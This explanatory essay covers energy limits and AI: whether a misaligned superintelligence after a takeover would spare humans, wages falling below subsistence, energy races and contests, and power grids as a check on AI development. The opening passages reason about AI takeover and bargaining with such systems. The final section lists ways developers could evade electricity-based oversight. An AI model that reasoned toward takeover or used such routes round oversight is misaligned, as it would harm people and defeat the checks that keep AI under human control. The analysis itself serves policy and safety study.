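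Soares argues that people might also not survive because a civilization that has built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. Christiano thinks an advanced system could guard against this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests assigning several superintelligent guards to every person, which would still use few resources. This argument is convincing for a system that already has secure control, but much less so during a takeover, when people could still seriously harm it.

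An indifferent system might spare people if they had something to trade. In exchange for sunlight, they would have to offer something the system could not get more easily elsewhere, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Human labour would probably not qualify. A promise not to fight might, because the system would gain so little from taking the Earth's share of sunlight that even slight resistance could outweigh the gain. But people would have to be able to do the system some harm, which becomes harder as it grows stronger.

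People therefore have the most to offer early, while they still control the computers and power stations that a system needs. They could help it in return for a guaranteed share of the energy later. This works only if the system keeps the bargain after it no longer needs them, and people must have good reason to expect that when they make the deal, but nobody can yet verify such a promise.

Other buyers might also exist. Aliens might pay to have humanity preserved, or a system might worry that a more powerful civilization will judge it by how it treated its creators. It might even suspect that it is in a simulation designed to test it. Suppose that a good verdict would bring it one per cent more resources. Accepting a month's delay is then worthwhile if the chance of such a judge exceeds

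1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ / 0.01 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

Almost anyone would give the idea a higher probability than that. But the system must also subtract the chance of a judge who would reward the opposite, such as one who admires ruthless efficiency, and nobody knows how to estimate either probability. The argument works only if kind judges are more likely, or more generous, than cruel ones, and if they care about humans in particular. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubts the second condition, because aliens who valued happy beings could create a trillion of them somewhere else.

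Greenblatt estimates about an 85 per cent chance that a system which has seized power would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and suffices. Including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. The same commenter gives at most a 15 per cent chance that a system would care even a little. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back rather than wait for industry to kill them by accident. They disagree mainly about what AI systems would want and how a takeover would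 go, and very little about how much energy it would take to keep people alive.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

AI systems that obeyed the law and never attacked anyone might still outbid people for energy and leave them without enough to live on. A common answer is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

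| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and buns, yet each country saves time if Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. In the same way, people could gain from trading with machines that were better at every job.

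The example assumes that both workforces exist whatever happens. It leaves out what the workers eat and whether someone else could use the same land more profitably. *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived even though they could still pull carts.

A superintelligence could compete with humans for land, because solar panels would produce far more energy than crops from the same field. A person needs about 100 watts of food. Crops turn between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the sunlight on a field into food, so that diet takes 10 to 100 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would turn the same sunlight into 2 to 20 kilowatts of electricity. Actual farming is near the top of this range, since the world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person and a solar farm of that size would deliver about 19 kilowatts.

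Suppose an AI system running on one H100 chip, which draws 0.7 kilowatts, could do any job a person can. The land that feeds one person could power between 3 and 28 such systems. If competition pushed the price of the systems' work down to the cost of their electricity, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of powering one system, which would buy between 4 and 35 per cent of the person's food. As Ricardo's law implies, the person could still find work and the employer would still gain from hiring them, but the wage would not buy enough food to live on.

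An H100 currently costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses over five years. If the price of its work had to cover both, a person doing the same work could earn enough to buy about 8 kilowatts, which would be enough for food if farming were efficient. The danger that people couldn't earn enough for food grows as hardware becomes cheaper and land and energy become the main costs.

### How far wages could fall

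Matthew Barnett set out the general case in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Suppose that output is

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI workers, K is capital such as factories, and W is land or any other input that investment cannot increase. The wage is aY/L. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). With c = 0.1, a millionfold expansion cuts wages to a quarter.

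Technology that made everything four times as productive would cancel that fall, so wages could rise for a long time. Barnett expects them to fall eventually because technology cannot improve for ever, while the number of AI workers can grow until each barely earns its running costs. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. The formula supports his forecast that wages will eventually fall, but the dates are his own judgement. He also notes that laws protecting human labour, or customers who prefer human workers, could keep wages up.

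Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar rule from a different model. As computing expands, wages approach the value of the computing resources that could do the same work, so workers earn a good wage only if those resources are valuable.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had reached the main result earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018). They assume that machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If an economy can produce more of everything else that workers and machines need, wages may end up where they started. If a resource such as land stays scarce, wages fall and the owners of that resource collect the gains. They call this possible outcome a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow until most people can barely feed themselves.

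*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) as two populations that share a fixed supply of land and energy. Each population grows or shrinks depending on how much it consumes per head. The supply can sustain many combinations of the two, but once all of it is in use, one population can grow only if the other shrinks. In the H100 example, one fewer person leaves room for 3 to 28 more machines. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's worry that superintelligent machines, or people enhanced to match them, could push most ordinary humans below subsistence without any violence. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek rejects the word "post-scarcity" because even cheap resources have a price.

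### Ownership, taxes and reserved land

People would not have to starve if wages fell, because wages are not the only source of income. In Korinek (2021), a set of slides, the long-run gains from AI go to the owners of land and energy. Under Barnett's formula, the millionfold expansion with c = 0.1 cuts wages to a quarter but raises the total income from land 250,000-fold. Someone who owned even a small field could live very well by renting it out. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even as wages collapse, because they also earn income from investments. But many people have no investments, so this depends on sharing the gains.

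Governments could share these gains through taxes. A tax on wages or factories can discourage people from working or building, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that revenue from such taxes could compensate everyone who would otherwise lose, without holding back production.

Another possibility is to reserve some land and energy for people and forbid their sale. People could then run an economy much like today's, regardless of wages outside the reserve. The ban would protect people who might otherwise sell their share too cheaply and leave their children with nothing. The reserve could be very small. A billionth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, would give each of them 48 megawatts, about 19,000 times what the average person uses now.

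All these remedies assume that someone enforces them. If AI systems came to control the courts and the police as well as the economy, people would keep their property only as long as the systems respected it. Some writers expect the systems would respect it, because a system that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protect it from stronger systems. This argument is plausible if there are many AI systems of different strengths, each worried about its own property, but it fails if they can agree on an exception that covers only humans.

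## How finite energy shapes races between expanding agents

Suppose two powers start with equal energy supplies, and one doubles its supply every 12 months while the other takes 15. After ten years the first has doubled ten times and the second eight, so the first has four times as much. That ratio doubles every five years while both keep growing at these rates.

A common ceiling stops the lead from widening but leaves it in place. If each power begins with 10 terawatts and keeps whatever it claims, the two will have claimed as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 14 years. The faster one then holds nearly seven times as much as the slower. If they can spread through the solar system, they claim the Sun's whole output after 45 years, and the ratio is about 500 to 1. It then freezes unless one takes energy from the other. For growth rates r₁ and r₂, the final ratio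 is roughly

(C/P₀)^(1 − r₂/r₁),

where P₀ is each power's starting supply and C is the ceiling. A higher ceiling therefore leaves these rivals less equal.

A head start has a similar effect. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, starting two years earlier means four times the production. At the faster speeds he considers possible, a one-year head start gives a lead of 2.8 to 1 if output doubles every eight months, and more than seven million to one if it doubles every 16 days.

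If everyone grows at the same percentage rate, shares stay fixed. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how AI might change that. Once output can buy more machine workers, a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one, and in the simplest model output follows

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If one economy starts twice as large as its rival, its lead grows to 11 to 1 by the time it is nine-tenths of the way to the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Physical limits would end such growth before that date. But countries that trade grow together, so one country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, though a country's share can rise, as Britain's did eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Rivals can also copy technology, which Forethought considers the most serious objection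 to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could do so only through a concerted effort to prevent copying.

### The cost of a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of rivals who spend resources to win a fixed prize. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. If the prize is worth V and the others spend S in total, a rival that spends x can expect to gain

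Vx/(x + S) − x.

Spending more pays until VS/(x + S)² = 1. With n equal rivals, S is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend

V(n − 1)/n.

Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, or half of it between them. Ten rivals each spend nine per cent, or 90 per cent in total. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so after subtracting what it spends, it can expect to gain only one per cent of the prize. If all of them halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and everyone would be better off, but each would then gain by spending a little more.

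The model assumes that the rivals value the prize equally, choose at the same time, care only about the average result and never recover what they spend. It also assumes that each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. If that chance were proportional to the square root of spending instead, the total waste would be half as large.

Another assumption is that rivals have this much energy to spend. Two powers with 10 terawatts each could not spend a quarter of the Sun's remaining light. In the model, they would spend everything they had, which would be a negligible share of the prize but a disaster for anyone who depended on those 20 terawatts.

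Treating the prize as fixed fits an energy supply that rivals have already claimed better than one that is still open. While some sunlight is unclaimed, some of the spending builds collectors and increases the energy rivals can use. Once all the sunlight is claimed, extra spending can only change each rival's share, apart from any gains in efficiency.

### Hanson's race at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies economics to interstellar colonists. "Seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there, and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them. If colonists differ and have enough time, selection fills the frontier with those who advance fastest.

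Suppose seeds take 20 years to cross ten light-years and only one in a hundred survives. A colony that waits 20 years before launching 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies, and if they do the same, its descendants advance ten light-years every 40 years. If its resources double every three years, it could have launched 100 seeds after ten years. Only one would survive, but its descendants would advance ten light-years every 30 years and outpace colonists who wait longer. Colonists at the frontier therefore grow as little as they can before moving on, and on average just one seed from each colony founds a new one.

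Tougher seeds are also very valuable. If colonists must send a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, halving the danger per light-year cuts that number to a million, so they would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the result of a colonization race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use whatever supports fast growth, and they may ignore most starlight because collecting it takes too long to benefit them. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. The race would therefore waste some resources and leave others untouched, and energy use could remain far below the physical limit.

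This would explain why nearby stars look unused. A survey of 230 stars similar to the Sun found that nearby matter intercepted less than one per cent of each star's light. But an empty region would look the same, as Hanson acknowledges. Better evidence for his model would be features that an empty region would lack, such as a distant wall of colonization, debris from old colonies, and a shortage of resources that allow rapid growth.

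He also warns that slower colonists might follow and use what the first wave left. If they travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach half the volume it did.

*Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make many short trips, which give selection many generations to work. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, involve few generations and use limited resources. The paper concedes that competition might still change how these colonists behave, because the plan does not aim for maximum speed.

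Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) asks how much colonists who care only about expansion ("Locusts") would gain over a civilization that also wants its people to live well ("Eudaimonians"). The Locusts would gain little by launching earlier, but much more by flying faster. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch would take six hours if a civilization used all its energy, and 25 days if it used one per cent. If the two civilizations started four light-years apart and their probes flew at the same speed, the Eudaimonians would still reach about 49 per cent of distant galaxies first despite this delay. But if the Locusts' probes were even 0.1 per cent faster, they would arrive first at any destination more than about 4,000 light-years away.

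Racing agents therefore have reason to use a lot of energy on speed. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, not counting fuel for braking, and gets a probe to Andromeda about 23,000 years sooner. Two rivals aiming for the same galaxy could keep using more energy to go faster, with each increase saving less time than the last.

### Expanding civilizations and human earliness

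Hanson and colleagues later built a simpler model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call civilizations "grabby" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they fill. The model's three parameters are how often such civilizations arise, how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time, and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four.

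Their main evidence is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires six unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows roughly as t⁶. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long is then about a million times as likely to produce intelligent life. Some dim stars will shine for trillions of years, which suggests that most civilizations should arise long after ours. Grabby civilizations would explain why we appeared so early, because they eventually fill the universe and prevent later civilizations from arising.

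This evidence is indirect. If planets around dim stars rarely support life, humanity may not be early. The model also does not show that expanding agents use up all the energy they can reach.

Astronomers have found no strong evidence of a civilization that uses energy on the scale of a galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this as support for the view that loud civilizations are rare or absent, but argues that machines might spread quietly. It therefore favours searches for alien artefacts, which other researchers have proposed looking for on the Moon. If the paper is right, the lack of visible civilizations is only weak evidence that agents don't expand. But quiet expanders would leave nearly all starlight unused, so they would not be competing at an energy ceiling.

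### Whether conquest would pay

If two civilizations had each filled a galaxy, either could grow further by taking what the other held. In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks the defender would usually win.

A galaxy-wide civilization might aim 10³⁵ watts of laser light at a planet in a neighbouring galaxy, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few milliseconds. (Wiblin says microseconds, but his figures do not support that.) An attacker in Andromeda would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that changes course unpredictably in the meantime would be hard to hit.

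Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they give more warning. One flying from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only has to push it slightly off course.

Invading ships also have to stop. An analysis quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) calls this their fundamental weakness, because they must carry braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probe, for example, weighs half a tonne at launch for every gram it delivers.

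Millidge concludes that conquering another galaxy would use more resources than it gained. This assumes that the defender has spread its industry among billions of moving habitats, which are somewhat less efficient than Dyson swarms. A civilization on one planet or in a swarm around one star is an easy target. Within the solar system, light reaches a target in minutes or hours, so the defender loses the main advantage of distance. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that better weapons, spacecraft mobility and tracking favour attackers in present military competition.

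Strong defences might make war less likely but intensify the race to settle, because arriving first is worth more if nobody can dislodge the first settler. Wiblin expects a land grab lasting a few million years to decide who holds the universe's resources for the long run. A finite supply could then drive rivals to hurry until they had claimed it all, and restrain them afterwards.

### Dividing a known total

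Rivals who know how much energy the Sun supplies can agree in advance on how to share it. Suppose the supply is worth 100, two sides are equally strong, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40 to war.

Unequal growth can undermine that agreement. If one side becomes four times as strong as the other, the weaker can expect only 16 from a war, a fifth of the 80 that would be left. The stronger could then break the agreement and offer 17. A side that expects to fall behind may therefore prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 40. Both would be better off if the faster-growing side could bind itself to the original terms, but it may have no way to do so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

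If striking first gives an advantage, there may be no division that both sides would accept. If a surprise attack succeeds 70 per cent of the time, each side can expect 56 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 56. Each side also has to verify what the other is doing. A large solar collector is easy to see, but from a distance it may be impossible to tell whether its beam will power a factory or serve as a weapon.

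Writers disagree about how dangerous such rivalries would make space. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this argument largely flawed and argues that delaying colonization is more dangerous.

With more than two rivals, alliances can also break up. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the rest, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, unless a shared ideology or a binding commitment made them feel safe.

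No agreement divides the solar system's energy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not allocate sunlight, and since 2015 American law has let companies own the materials they extract there. Forethought does not settle whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. A country that expected to do so would have little reason to agree on shares beforehand, even though everyone else would have a strong reason to want an agreement.

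### Why low growth may be unstable

Binder doubts that countries would keep an agreement to grow slowly. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, which would always be tempting.

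This is a strong argument that restraint requires enforcement, but other countries might have time to respond. A country that starts with one per cent of its rivals' output and doubles every year needs nearly seven years to catch up even if they stand still, and they could begin growing as soon as they noticed. If its output doubled every 16 days, however, the rivals would have 106 days, which is very little time for governments to agree on a response.

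Finite energy puts agents that respond late at a greater disadvantage, because the best sites and orbits may already be taken. Hanson (2008) thinks the outcome of expansion into space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

### Electricity as a lever on AI

Governments that wanted to slow or monitor AI development would need something they could observe and control. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and most need a grid connection. Before granting one, a regulator could require the operator to disclose who will use the computers and for what, and to show that it can shut them down in an emergency.

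Some rules already work in a similar way, though they exist to manage energy rather than AI risk. Quebec's public utility has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use each year. Ireland requires new data centres to provide their own generating capacity, and Singapore allocates data centre capacity through a government selection process. Officials cannot tell from these rules whether an AI system is dangerous. A utility could cut off the power, but another authority would have to judge when that was necessary.

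Rising efficiency weakens this kind of control. Suppose the power needed to train a system with a given ability halves every year. A system that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need 12.5 megawatts after three years, about as much as a traditional data centre typically uses. After ten years it would need about 100 kilowatts, as much as 80 American homes use. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would soon be inspecting ordinary businesses. Limits on electricity can therefore slow the largest projects of the day for longer than they can keep a particular ability out of reach.

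Developers can also generate their own power. A site with gas turbines is still visible and needs fuel, land and usually permits, but the grid operator cannot switch it off. Splitting the work among many small sites would make it harder to detect, though slow connections between them might make training less efficient. If the data centers were in orbit, the authorities that license launches and radio frequencies would have control instead of utilities. Once a company has trained a system, anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere, often with far less power than training took.

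A country that alone limits electricity for AI also risks falling behind, as Binder argues about robots. Mutual limits would be easier to accept if each side could check the other's power stations and cooling equipment by satellite. These checks could show roughly how much computing a large site could support, but inspectors would still need access to the computers to find out what they were running.
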